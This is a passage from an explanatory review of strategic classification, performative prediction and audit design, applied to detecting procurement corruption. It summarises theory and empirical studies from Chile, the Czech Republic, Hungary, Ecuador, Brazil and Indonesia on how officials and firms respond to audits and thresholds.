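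The agency can anticipate this and publish a cut-off of 28 days instead. A buyer who had planned 20 days would pay 2 for the extra eight, which is no better than being flagged. A buyer who had planned 21 pays 1.75 and passes. The classifier again classifies everyone correctly, but honest buyers who had planned 21 to 27 days must wait up to a week longer than they need to. The burden can also be unequal, since waiting costs some buyers more than others.

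The higher cut-off works only because the model assumes that two buyers with the same planned deadline lose the same amount by extending it. That is doubtful in procurement, where a corrupt buyer loses almost nothing by waiting but an honest one may need a road finished before winter. If a corrupt buyer loses 0.10 per extra day and an honest one loses 0.25, rigged tenders planned for nine days or more will pass the 28-day cut-off. No cut-off separates the rigged tenders from the honest ones, because the agency would have to demand 40 days to stop every rigged tender, and would then flag every honest tender planned for 21 to 32 days.

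With many features, the problem has a simple solution if costs are "separable", which roughly means that a change costs the difference in price between the new features and the old ones. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. Hardt and colleagues show that an optimal rule for the agency is then to rank cases by how much their features cost to attain, and pass those above some cut-off. A feature that people can change for free gets no weight, however well it predicted misconduct in the past. For costs in general, finding even a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

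They also tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can get past a filter by removing a link to malware, but the message then loses its purpose. The method beat a standard classifier with only a small amount of gaming, even when its estimates of what spammers lose by changing a message were somewhat wrong. The reviews were real but the gaming was simulated, so the test doesn't establish that spammers respond as the model assumes.

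### When the model changes the data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a framework for the feedback loop between a model and the data used to retrain it. Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution D. The paper replaces D with D(θ), the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying a model with parameters θ.

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction in which D(θ) comes from each person's best response. The framework also covers predictions that change the outcome itself. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating the framework as merely a restatement of Goodhart's law, and self-fulfilling predictions like this one support that warning.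 Another survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), notes that the framework assumes a certain smoothness in how people respond, whereas other models specify what people want. An analyst can therefore use the framework without knowing anyone's costs.

Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, a number for how badly model θ predicts case z. There are two ways for a model to be good. A stable model θₛ has the lowest average loss on the data that it produces itself:

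θₛ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₛ)

An analyst who deploys it, collects new data and retrains will get the same model back. An optimal model θₒ has the lowest average loss after everyone has responded to it:

θₒ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The first formula compares models on the same data. In the second, each model is judged on the data that it would produce.

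Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ, and their arithmetic also applies to suppliers. Suppose that, without any scoring, 70% of suspicious-looking suppliers and 30% of ordinary-looking ones cheat. The model predicts a cheating rate of 0.5 + θ for the suspicious group and 0.5 − θ for the other. A bad score makes cheating more likely, perhaps because honest buyers avoid the supplier, and a good score makes it less likely, so the true rates become 0.7 + 0.25θ and 0.3 − 0.25θ.

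A model trained on the old data has θ = 0.2 and predicts that 70% of suspicious suppliers will cheat. Once it is in use, 75% do. After the analyst retrains it, the model predicts 75%, and the true rate rises to 76.25%. Repeated retraining settles at the stable model, where θ is about 0.267 and the prediction and the true rate are both about 77%.

The optimal model has θ = 0.4. It predicts that 90% of suspicious suppliers will cheat, when in fact 80% do. Yet its mean squared error is lower, at 0.170 against 0.179, because it widens the gap between the two groups' actual cheating rates, which makes each supplier's conduct easier to predict.

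Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call this second route to accuracy "steering", to distinguish it from learning. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model produces never contradict it. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, likewise warn that stable models can be far from optimal. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that it is always possible to predict social events accurately, however the predictions influence them, but that such predictions are often undesirable.

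Both kinds of model are defined in terms of prediction error, so neither is quite what an anti-corruption agency wants. A detector that drove every suspicious supplier to cheat would have very little prediction error.

### When retraining settles

Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities. The first, the sensitivity ε, is how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure this shift by the earth mover's distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move multiplied by how far it has to move. The second, β, limits how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters. The third, γ, is how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best fit.

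They prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

People's reaction to a revised model has to be weak compared with how tightly the data constrain the model. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the supplier example, the distance shrinks to a quarter of its previous value each round.

If people react more strongly, retraining can make the predictions alternate without ever settling. Suppose an agency predicts a single rate of misconduct for everybody and inspects everybody if the prediction is at least 50%. Suppose also that everyone cheats unless the agency inspects. A prediction of 100% leads to inspections, so nobody cheats, and the model retrained on the new data predicts 0%. The agency then stops inspecting, everyone cheats, and the next model predicts 100% again. The sensible policy is to keep inspecting even when the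 data show no misconduct, but an agency that always follows its latest model will never settle on that policy.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated retraining with data on 18,357 borrowers, who could alter three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when sensitivity was low and failed to settle when it was high. Only one of the sensitivities they tried met the theorem's condition, so retraining can evidently sometimes settle without the theorem's guarantee.

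When repeated retraining doesn't settle on a stable model, a better algorithm won't reliably find one. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that finding even an approximately stable model can become intractable as soon as εβ/γ is slightly above 1. The problem is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. An analyst could raise γ with a heavier penalty on large weights, as in ridge regression, but they warn that this can eliminate the meaningful solutions. At the extreme, the model gives no weight to any feature, which makes it perfectly stable but useless.

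### Gaming, improvement and causes

In Hardt and colleagues' game, a person's true label is fixed in advance, so every change of features is gaming. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, allow the truth to change as well. Let Y be how honest a contract really is. They measure the improvement that a classifier f brings about as

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y before]

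If I(f) is positive, the classifier encourages improvement; otherwise, it encourages gaming. Because I(f) is an average, a classifier that led one firm in ten to reform and the other nine to hide their misconduct better would count as encouraging improvement.

Whether a classifier encourages people to improve or only to appear better depends largely on whether its features cause good conduct or are only signs of it. Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that prefers applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing teaches people to program, applicants who contribute more to impress the company become better programmers. If good programmers simply tend to contribute more, the extra work makes applicants look better without improving their programming. Past data could show the same correlation in both cases.

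The number of bids for a contract is ambiguous in the same way. Real rivals may restrain a corrupt buyer, for instance by complaining when the specifications change at the last minute, so attracting more of them could reduce corruption. A courtesy bid counts the same in the records but has no such effect.

A classifier can encourage improvement even if it uses only a sign of good conduct. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, a cause X affects the true quality Y, which affects a sign Z. The classifier uses only Z, but people improve if changing X and Z together is easier than changing Z alone. Similarly, a buyer who needs a second bid might find it easier to write more open specifications than to find an accomplice who will keep quiet.

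An agency therefore can't tell from old records which features it should reward. Miller and colleagues prove that designing classifiers that encourage improvement is as hard as working out which variables cause which. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) instead uses people's responses to a classifier to discover which features affect the outcome. To do this in procurement, the agency would have to find out how honest contracts really were after buyers had responded to the classifier, including contracts that now looked clean.

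Gaming isn't always blameworthy in these models. An honest buyer who lengthens a tender's deadline only to avoid a false flag is also gaming, because the change doesn't make the tender any more honest.

### Audits as a price on faking

An agency that can change only its classifier has to discount any feature that people can easily fake. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) let the agency check the features as well. In their running example, a loan applicant is one point short of a pass. The applicant can gain the point honestly by earning a credential, at a cost of 0.6, or fake it by overstating assets, at a cost of 0.2, or income, at a cost of 0.3. A pass is worth 1, a rejection 0 and getting caught −1, so someone caught faking ends up 2 worse off than someone who passes.

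The expected cost of faking is the cost of the fake plus 2 times the chance of detection. With a 5% chance of detection, overstating assets costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. With a 40% chance, it costs 0.2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead.

| Chance of detection | Cost of faking assets | Cost of faking income | Cost of earning the credential | Applicant's choice |
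|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Fakes assets |
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Fakes assets |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Earns the credential (ties count as deterred) |
| 40% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 | Earns the credential |

In general, an audit deters faking if pΔ ≥ D, where p is the chance of detection, Δ is what the applicant loses if caught, and D is what faking saves compared with the honest route. Here D is 0.4 and Δ is 2, so a 20% chance of detection is enough. If the honest route costs more than a pass is worth, audits make the applicant give up instead of improving.

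How easily people can game a feature therefore depends partly on how often someone checks it. If two procurement offices applied the same classifier to similar firms but checked ownership records at different rates, firms might fake their records in one and report honestly in the other. An agency could keep a useful but fakeable feature if it verified that feature often enough, but it would also have to check the features people could fake instead. If the lender checked only assets, for example, the applicant would overstate income at a cost of 0.3.

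More checking can make things worse, because audits also accuse innocent people. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 suppliers are qualified and the other 200 would have to fake a feature to pass. As before, faking costs 0.2, a pass is worth 1 and getting caught costs 2. Suppose also that an audit that catches each faker with probability p wrongly accuses each qualified supplier with probability p/10. The fakers give up once p reaches 40%, because the expected cost of faking is then 0.2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1, the value of a pass. At that level the audit wrongly accuses 32 qualified suppliers on average. Raising p to 100% increases that number to 80 and deters no more faking, since all the fakers have already given up.

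Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that the right amount of verification is the least that makes faking unprofitable. The example has a sharp optimum at 40% because all the fakers in it are alike. When people differ in how much they lose by getting caught, each increase in auditing deters a few more of them. The agency then does best to stop before it has deterred everybody, so some remaining gaming does not mean the audits have failed.

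An agency can also deter the same people with fewer checks and a harsher penalty. A 4% chance of losing 20 has the same expected loss as a 40% chance of losing 2. Fewer checks would lead to about three wrongful accusations instead of 32, but each would carry ten times the penalty. If the harm of a wrongful accusation grows with the square of the penalty, as in one version of the model, the total harm is ten times as great. An agency that doesn't bear this harm will still prefer the harsher penalty, because it saves on checks.

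### A simulation of firms that learn

The people in these models work out their best response immediately. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) instead simulates firms that learn by trial and error. It concerns regulation in general and examines whether rules that a computer can check make it easier for firms to settle just inside the legal limit.

Each simulated market had 80 firms and ran for 240 periods. Each period, every firm chose one of seven strategies, ranging from doing more than the law required to openly breaking it. Firms kept track of how well each strategy had paid and sometimes copied profitable competitors. The simulation ran 30 times under each of five types of regulation, and the main results come from the last 30% of each run.

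The simulation records a firm's actual conduct separately from the noisy signal that the regulator sees. The share of firms just inside the limit was 36.7% under vague rules and 41.1% under machine-readable rules. Measured by the regulator's signal, the share rose from 28.1% to 40.3%. A regulator who relied on the signal would have seen a rise of about 12 percentage points, when the actual rise was about four. An index of consumer harm also rose, from 0.175 to 0.202.

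Adjusting the limit and the audit rate in response to these results reduced harm only slightly, to 0.194, and had no clear effect on how many firms stayed near the limit. A design with some randomness in its audits, and extra reviews when harm seemed high, reduced the share of firms just inside the limit to 38.0% and harm to 0.177, about the level under vague rules, without increasing the expected number of audits. Most of the reduction in harm came from the reviews. In a smaller set of runs, harm was 0.197 without the reviews and 0.179 without the randomness. Replacing both with an increase in the audit rate from 12% to 16% left harm at 0.196.

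These numbers describe an invented market in which the costs, profits and harms of each strategy are design choices rather than estimates from real firms. Machine-readable rules made the regulator's signal more precise, but they also came with faster copying between firms and quicker adjustment to the limit, among other assumptions. When the rules made only the signal more precise, 37.6% of firms were just inside the limit, compared with 41.3% under the full set of assumptions. Most of the effect on conduct therefore comes from the assumptions about how clear rules help firms learn. The benefit of the anti-gaming design also depends on the definition of "just inside". With a band nearly twice as wide, the design no longer reduced the share of firms near the limit.

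### Known rules, known costs and single actors

All the experiments with these models use simulated responses, so they can show that the reasoning is consistent but not that officials and firms behave this way. Procurement also differs from the models' assumptions in several ways.

Most of the models assume that people know the rule. Hardt and colleagues defend publishing it, arguing that secrets leak and that outsiders can often infer a classifier from its decisions. In practice, a buyer may have only a rough idea of what triggers a flag. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) models people who know only how likely various rules are. The agency then has to decide how much to reveal, and finding the best answer is NP-hard in general. Audits raise a similar problem because people respond to what they believe the chance of detection is. If suppliers think it is 5%, a true rate of 40% won't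 deter them until they learn of it.

Buyers can take years to learn what triggers a flag, but performative prediction in its basic form assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, whether in its first month or its fifth year. If buyers need three years, an agency that retrains every year could see its model stabilize before most of them have responded.

The agency also has to know what gaming costs. An economist might estimate the cost of keeping a tender open for another week, but the people involved in a courtesy bid have good reason to keep its price secret. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti study an agency that starts without knowing these costs and learns from the results of its own audits. They note that firms that deal with the agency repeatedly could mislead it by gaming less for a while.

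Finally, each person in the mathematical models responds alone, but a rigged tender may need a buyer, a favoured firm and a second firm willing to lose. How hard it is for them to fake competition depends on how much they trust one another. Members of a cartel can take turns losing, which makes a second bid very easy to arrange.

The agency is also made up of people who may want different things, such as the analyst who sets the cut-off, the inspector who visits the site and the manager who reports the results. Even in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, where one decision-maker controls everything, the best audit rate changes if the agency gets credit for the people it catches as well as for those it deters.

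## How buyers, suppliers and taxpayers change their behaviour under audit

The models of gaming do not show how officials and firms respond when a real agency inspects them. Economists have measured such responses in Chile, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Ecuador, Brazil and Indonesia. They studied audit checklists, legal thresholds and tax cross-checks rather than classifiers, so their results apply only partly to machine-learning detectors.

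### A secret score in Chile

In 2011 and 2012, Chile's national comptroller used a secret score to help choose which hospitals, schools, ministries and other public bodies to audit for compliance with procurement rules. Government policy favoured auctions, in which the buyer publishes its criteria and any qualified firm can bid. The alternative was a direct contract, for which the buyer picks a supplier and usually needs only one quote. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024), in *Distortion by Audit*, found that the audits led to fewer auctions, although the comptroller's staff had assumed they would, if anything, lead to more.

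Simply comparing audited bodies with the rest would be misleading, because the comptroller tended to audit large or risky ones. The score helped avoid this problem. It measured a body's importance by its budget, assets, staff and similar quantities, with weights that changed every year. It mattered most for the roughly 59% of bodies that the comptroller considered medium-risk. For each of its internal units, the comptroller divided the range of scores into three equal parts and generally audited a larger share of the bodies in the higher parts. The bodies didn't know the score existed, so they couldn't aim to score just below a cutoff.

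A hospital just above a cutoff should therefore resemble one just below it in everything except its chance of an audit. A regression discontinuity design uses this similarity by fitting one line to the bodies below the cutoff and another to those above, then measuring the gap between the lines at the cutoff. Gerardino and colleagues found that the share of bodies audited jumped by 16 to 19 percentage points at the cutoff, depending on the specification. They call the design "fuzzy" because crossing the cutoff made an audit more likely but not certain.

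At the same cutoffs, the share of spending that went through auctions fell by 7 to 9 percentage points, and the share that went through direct contracts rose by 6 to 8, a large change given that direct contracts made up only about 18% of spending nationally. Over half of the increase came from purchases that officials justified as emergencies, which normally accounted for about 1% of spending. Officials can turn almost any purchase into an emergency by delaying it long enough, and auditors find it hard to check afterwards whether the emergency was real. Neither total spending nor the mix of products changed noticeably, so a change in what these bodies needed is unlikely to explain the shift.

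The evidence that audits pushed buyers away from auctions is good, but the size of the effect of a single audit is unknown. Dividing the 8-point fall in auctions by the 0.18 rise in the chance of an audit implies that one audit lowers the share of auctions by about 44 points, and the study's own estimates of this kind range from 38 to 49 points. Gerardino and colleagues advise caution, partly because the margins of error are very wide. They also consider the link between the cutoff and the audits too weak to support the division, which can give a badly wrong answer when the denominator is this uncertain. The F-statistic, a standard measure of the link's strength, was between 5.3 and 6.9, well below the benchmark of about 16.4 that they cite.

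The effect appeared in the year of the audit, grew over that year, and was about half as large in the next. Even if officials had learned something lasting about auditors, the effect may have faded partly because the comparison bodies began to behave the same way. That would mean the distortion had spread instead of disappearing. The comptroller audited many of those bodies a year later, and in a later survey, 80% of procurement officers said they learned about auditing from other public bodies. Staff turnover and an expectation that the audit rules would change could also explain the fading.

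The move away from auctions also changed who won contracts. At the cutoffs, the chance that a contract went to a supplier new to that buyer fell by 2 to 5 percentage points, from about 17%. Large firms and firms from other regions also won less often. Prices rose by an estimated 10% to 15% for products with clear units, such as litres or kilograms, where the move away from auctions was large. Products with clear units made up only 2% of spending.

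### Why officials moved away from auctions

The comptroller's protocol contained 95 possible checks, of which 53 were specific to auctions and only 4 to 7 to direct contracts, depending on the size of the purchase. To see what this meant in practice, the comptroller ran additional audits in 2015 at 18 randomly selected bodies, and its auditors recorded every check they made on 105 contracts.

| Average per contract | Direct contract | Auction |
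|---|---|---|
| Checks made | 19 | 51 |
| Infractions found | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Infractions per 100 checks | about 9 | about 9 |
| Chance of a formal investigation | 12% | 24% |

The third row, which follows from the first two, suggests that officials ran auctions about as carefully as direct contracts. Auditors found more wrong with auctions because they checked more steps. If an official makes a mistake at each step with probability q and auditors check n steps, the expected number of infractions is nq. An official can reduce that number by taking more care, which lowers q, or, with less work, by choosing a procedure with fewer steps, which lowers n.

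Buyers don't use auctions and direct contracts for the same kinds of purchase, so the contracts in the table might differ in other ways. Gerardino and colleagues therefore adjusted for the product, the amount and the timing, and the gap in checks barely changed. About 90% of the gap came from the stage when the buyer awards the contract, where the two procedures differ most. Delivery and payment look much the same under both.

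In a 2021 survey of 213 procurement officers, under a fifth thought an infraction was very likely to lead to criminal sanctions, demotion or dismissal. Two-thirds thought a reprimand from a supervisor was very likely, and about half expected damage to their professional standing. Even so, 73% rated the discovery of typical infractions as at least as bad as losing 5% of their salary. An agency might therefore regard an audit finding as a minor correction, while the person responsible for it is willing to go to some trouble to avoid another.

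Two other explanations fit the evidence poorly. Public bodies near the cutoffs that had just been audited had a 44% to 49% chance of being audited again the next year, so their officials had little reason to feel safe. The audit is also unlikely to have left officials too busy to organise auctions, since the median officer reported spending only five hours on one.

An agency could remove the incentive to avoid auctions by making auctions and direct contracts equally risky for a careful official. Gerardino and colleagues suggest checking only a sample of the steps in an auction, auditing direct contracts more often, or looking harder at the reason given for avoiding an auction. The last would test claims of an emergency, which officials used to justify most of the extra direct contracts.

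### Contract values just below a threshold

Many countries let buyers use a simpler procedure for contracts below a certain value. The buyer usually estimates that value before the tender begins, so an official who wants less scrutiny can set the estimate just below the threshold.

Economists look for manipulation of contract values around a threshold by counting contracts in narrow bands of value. Without manipulation, the counts should change smoothly from one band to the next. Manipulation produces "bunching", an excess of contracts just below the threshold. The analyst fits a smooth curve to the counts in bands further away and uses it to predict the counts just below the threshold. The surplus over this prediction is the estimate of manipulation.

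Palguta and Pertold's *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (2017) studies a Czech reform of July 2006. For contracts below a new value threshold, the reform let buyers choose which firms to invite, as long as they invited at least five. An earlier draft, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (2015), gives estimates for more than 45,000 procurements. In construction, the estimated surplus just below the threshold was 581 contracts, about nine times the number that a smooth curve predicts for a single band of contract values. The surplus was 501 contracts for services and 282 for goods. The three surpluses together equal about 11% of all contracts awarded under the simplified procedure.

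People's preference for round estimates, such as exactly 20 million, could produce a similar cluster of contracts. The draft therefore compares each band with the same band before the reform. This gives smaller estimates, but the number of construction contracts in the last band before the threshold still rose by 156%. The cluster also stayed at the threshold from 2007 to 2010 while construction prices changed, so it is hard to attribute to real demand for projects of that size.

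An official may keep a contract below a threshold simply to save weeks of paperwork. To look for worse motives, Palguta and Pertold examined firms with anonymous owners, which were then legal in the Czech Republic because shares could belong to whoever held the certificates. After the reform, the chance that such a firm won a construction contract just below the threshold roughly tripled, rising by about 3 percentage points. On these contracts, anonymously owned firms' prices were also about 9 percentage points higher, relative to the buyer's estimate, than those of firms with known owners. This is good evidence that some officials used the threshold to favour particular firms. But anonymously owned firms won fewer than 3% of all the contracts in the data, so favours to them can't explain most of the contracts just below the threshold.

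Hungary introduced a similar rule in 2011. For goods and services worth less than 25 million forint (about $90,000), a buyer could invite as few as three firms instead of holding an open auction. Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found the same sort of spike, which had not existed before the reform. The 2017 version of the paper shows that, among tenders that included at least one of the 500 biggest winners of public contracts, the spike was larger for those with a politically connected bidder.

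The Hungarian data also help to separate the effect of discretion from the kind of buyer who wants it. In a comparison at the threshold, winners under the invitation procedure were about 32% less productive. Once Szucs accounts for buyers who deliberately moved their contracts below the threshold, the effect of the procedure itself is only 10% to 12%. Much of the original gap thus reflects buyers who would have chosen weak suppliers anyway. A value just below a threshold can therefore be a useful red flag even where the procedure does little harm, because it helps to identify buyers who lowered contract values to use the procedure, although they could avoid the flag by setting values a little lower still.

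*Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) distinguishes two ways officials in Colombia can reduce the recorded value of a contract: lowering the value of the contract itself, or splitting it into several smaller ones. An agency can detect splitting by adding up purchases from the same supplier, as Paraguay's system does for similar purchases by the same buyer. When Szucs added up Hungarian contracts by buyer, supplier and year, the spike remained, so splitting was probably not the main method there. Some buyers seem to have bought less than they wanted so that they could choose the seller.

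When a procurement threshold changes, contracts tend to cluster at the new one. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) found this pattern after Czech reforms changed the thresholds in 2012 and 2016.

### Revenue and costs in Ecuador

Tax authorities can check a company's declared revenue against what its customers report paying it. Ecuador began doing this on a large scale in 2011. Over two years, its tax authority emailed almost 8,000 notices asking firms to correct returns that declared less revenue than other records showed. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) compares the firms' returns from before and after the notices.

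Most firms did nothing. Between 11% and 19% filed a new return, depending on the tax year. Some never received the email, and the law allowed prosecution for ignoring a notice only if the authority had delivered it by hand.

Firms that raised their declared revenue also raised their declared costs, by 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Since the tax falls on profit, this cancelled nearly all of the correction. In the rounds where the notice stated the amount, a firm found to have left out $100,000 of revenue typically added about $93,000 of revenue and $89,000 of costs, so its taxable profit rose by less than $4,000. Carrillo and colleagues estimate that the exercise raised about $2 million in tax. It would have raised around $23 million if the firms that replied had declared all the missing revenue and left their costs unchanged.

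These changes cannot reflect better business conduct, because the tax years in question were already over. Some of the added costs may have been genuine, because firms sometimes leave out real costs as well as revenue to look smaller and attract less attention. But the most frequent adjustment was to "Other Administrative Costs", which the authority can hardly verify without visiting the firm. And 28% of the notified firms had originally declared no revenue, which is unlikely to be an accident when the sums are large.

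Firms' responses also depended on what the notices disclosed. In the first round, the authority told firms only that it had found a discrepancy. Those that raised their reported revenue added 36 cents per dollar of the true gap, and 6% of the firms that filed new returns matched the authority's figure. In the later rounds, the authority included the figure in the notice, and 36% matched it exactly. The rounds covered different firms and tax years, so the difference may partly reflect those changes. Still, the firms seem to have treated the authority's figure as the amount they had to admit to. That figure left out sales for which the authority had no records, such as most cash sales to consumers, so a firm could match it and still be hiding revenue.

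### Suppliers that take their business elsewhere

An audit may discourage suppliers from overcharging the audited town, but they can also work for other towns. Lichand and Fernandes (2019), in *The Dark Side of the Contract*, studied this using contracts from the Brazilian state of São Paulo between 2011 and 2015. Brazil's audit lottery let them compare contracts by whether the buyer, the supplier, both or neither had previously experienced an audit. They measured over-invoicing as the amount by which invoices exceeded the budget for the goods or services.

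When only the buyer had experienced an audit, spending was up to 29% lower and over-invoicing was at least 29% less likely. When only the supplier had, spending was up to 23% higher and over-invoicing was at least 47% more likely. After weighting these effects by how common each kind of contract was, Lichand and Fernandes estimate that past audits increased the overall probability of over-invoicing by 0.65%. Without the displacement, they would have reported a fall of about 6%.

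Displacement of this kind can mislead an evaluation even when audits are assigned by lottery. In a hypothetical example, 100 audited towns and 100 unaudited towns each start with ten padded contracts. Audits eliminate one in each audited town and push another into an unaudited town, leaving eight in each audited town and eleven in each of the others. An evaluator who compares the two groups will find a gap of three per town and credit the audits with preventing 300 padded contracts, when the total has fallen by only 100.

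The Brazilian estimates also have weaknesses. An invoice can exceed its budget for honest reasons, such as a rise in the price of medicine. The lottery selected towns for audit at random, but it did not randomise how many towns each supplier worked in. Suppliers that worked in many towns were more likely to have one of them audited, so the results depend on separating the effect of the audit from other differences between large and small suppliers.

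Audits displaced legitimate activity too. Local immunisation coverage and the number of hospital beds per person fell after audits nearby. Officials may have lost interest in purchases that no longer offered a kickback, or feared that auditors would mistake a procedural slip for corruption. Lichand and Fernandes find signs of both. The government also assigned procurement training at random, and suppliers were less able to expand into towns whose officials had received it, which suggests that fear played some part.

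Colonnelli and Prem (2017), in *Corruption and Firms*, found that economic activity rose after audits in Brazil, mostly in sectors that depend on government, and that nearby municipalities also benefited. This suggests the audits removed an obstacle to honest business. The gains nearby are harder to interpret, since suppliers who moved there to escape scrutiny would also have added to local activity. Colonnelli, Lagaras and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Corruption*, found that firms exposed by the audits won fewer public contracts but, contrary to what one might expect, grew larger on average.

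### Audits that reduced corruption

There is also strong evidence that audits deter misconduct. The clearest comes from *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken's experiment with more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Government auditors normally examined about 4% of such projects, but Olken arranged for randomly chosen villages to learn before construction began that an audit was certain. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material they contained, and compared the likely cost with the village's reported spending. The certainty of an audit reduced the missing share of spending by about 8 percentage points.

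The engineers measured the road itself, so a village could not have produced this result by keeping better receipts. But there was some displacement, as project officials in the audited villages gave more of the paid work to their relatives, which an audit of materials and money would not easily reveal.

*Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) studies an experiment in which Brazil's federal government temporarily raised the risk of an audit for randomly chosen municipalities. Raising the annual risk by about 20 percentage points lowered the share of procurement processes with irregularities by about 15 points. The quality of health services, as measured by user surveys, did not noticeably change.

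*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) examines the longer-term effect of Brazil's audit lottery. The data cover 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to Varella's summary, *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* (2020), so nearly 300 were repeat audits. Earlier audits had been assigned at random, so the economists could compare municipalities on their second audit with those on their first. Municipalities with an earlier audit had about 8% less corruption. They were also about 20% more likely to face later legal action, which suggests that local politicians had come to expect consequences.

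Both Brazilian studies measured corruption by what auditors found, so better hiding would also have reduced the measured amount. This is less of a worry for Zamboni and Litschig, because the announcement alone would have taught officials little about how auditors work. It matters more for municipalities that had already watched auditors go through their files. And if suppliers moved their padded invoices to municipalities without an earlier audit, the 8% would overstate the overall reduction, as in the example of the 200 towns.

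### What separates deterrence from distortion

How people respond to an audit depends largely on the easiest way to avoid a bad finding. In the Indonesian villages, officials who expected an audit of their road could do little except spend more of the money on it. A Chilean official could cut the expected number of infractions by more than half by declaring an emergency, and firms in Ecuador could report additional costs. The audits in Chile might have had a different effect if they had examined the justification for every direct contract as closely as the steps of an auction.

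The effect of audits must also depend on how much corruption there was to deter. Chile ranked 20th least corrupt of 176 countries at the time, so many of the infractions were probably honest mistakes. When audits mostly catch mistakes, careful officials have as much reason as corrupt ones to avoid the procedures that auditors check most. Where theft is widespread, the same checklist could deter enough of it to make up for the loss of some auctions.

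The studies also measured different things. Zamboni and Litschig measured the effect of facing a higher risk of audit. The Chilean study measured the effect of being just above a cutoff among bodies that all faced some risk, so it mostly reflects what officials learned from the experience. It does not show that Chile would have had more auctions with no audits, because without audits buyers might have ignored the auction rules altogether.

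Less competition isn't always harmful. Gerardino and colleagues note several studies in which buyers with more discretion got better prices or quality, particularly in countries with capable public administrations. In Chile, however, the fall in new suppliers and the heavy use of emergencies suggest that less competition did harm.

### From audit rules to learned classifiers

In Chile, public bodies responded to what the auditors checked, not to the score that helped select them for audit. They didn't know about the score, and a hospital could hardly have made itself smaller to avoid selection. An agency that keeps its classifier secret will still send inspectors to the cases the classifier flags, and people will learn what those inspectors look for.

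A classifier trained on audit results can also reproduce the auditors' habits. In the Chilean data, auctions led to a formal investigation twice as often as direct contracts. A model trained to predict investigations would probably learn that auctions are riskier, although officials made mistakes at about the same rate per check in both. If the comptroller then used the model to choose which contracts to audit, auctions would receive even more scrutiny and officials would have another reason to avoid them.

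The evidence on bunching applies less directly to classifiers. A legal threshold is a single published number, so an official knows exactly what value to stay below. People respond quickly to a rule they can read. In the Czech Republic, contracts for goods and services bunched below the new thresholds within six months of the reform. A classifier may combine dozens of features, and few people outside the agency could say how much each one counts. Some might learn by trial and error, so an experiment in Kenya with learned rules, described later, is a closer test.

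Ecuador's cross-checks come closest to an automated detector, since a computer compared two figures and officials sent notices about the difference. An agency that explains its flags faces the same problem as the Ecuadorian authority. If it tells a supplier that it flagged a contract because the winning price was 18% above a reference price, the supplier learns which figure to change and by how much. Fairness may still require the explanation, because a supplier with a good reason for the price needs to know what to respond to.

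The effect sizes in these studies do not carry over to classifiers, because people's responses will depend on the classifier's features, the penalties and the alternatives open to them, all of which differ from the conditions studied. An agency can also retrain a classifier, which is an advantage over a fixed checklist. The Chilean protocol was the same in 2015 as in 2011. A model retrained every year could pick up the rise in emergency purchases, provided that auditors examined enough of them to produce labels.

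### The falling cost of false paperwork

Many of these checks rely on documents, and AI has made convincing documents much easier to produce. In August 2026 a US appeals board found that a contractor may have used AI to falsify financial documents in a payment dispute (Robles, 2026, *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents*). A legal expert told Robles that the federal government was "fully unprepared for how bad" such fraud would become. One uncertain case can't establish how common this fraud is, but easier forgery probably makes it more tempting.

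In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's loan-applicant example, a 20% chance of detection was enough to make faking pointless. If AI cuts the cost of a fake from 20% of the value of a pass to 5%, the chance of detection needed to deter faking rises to 27.5%. An agency that kept checking at the old rate would receive more fakes, even though people were no less honest than before.

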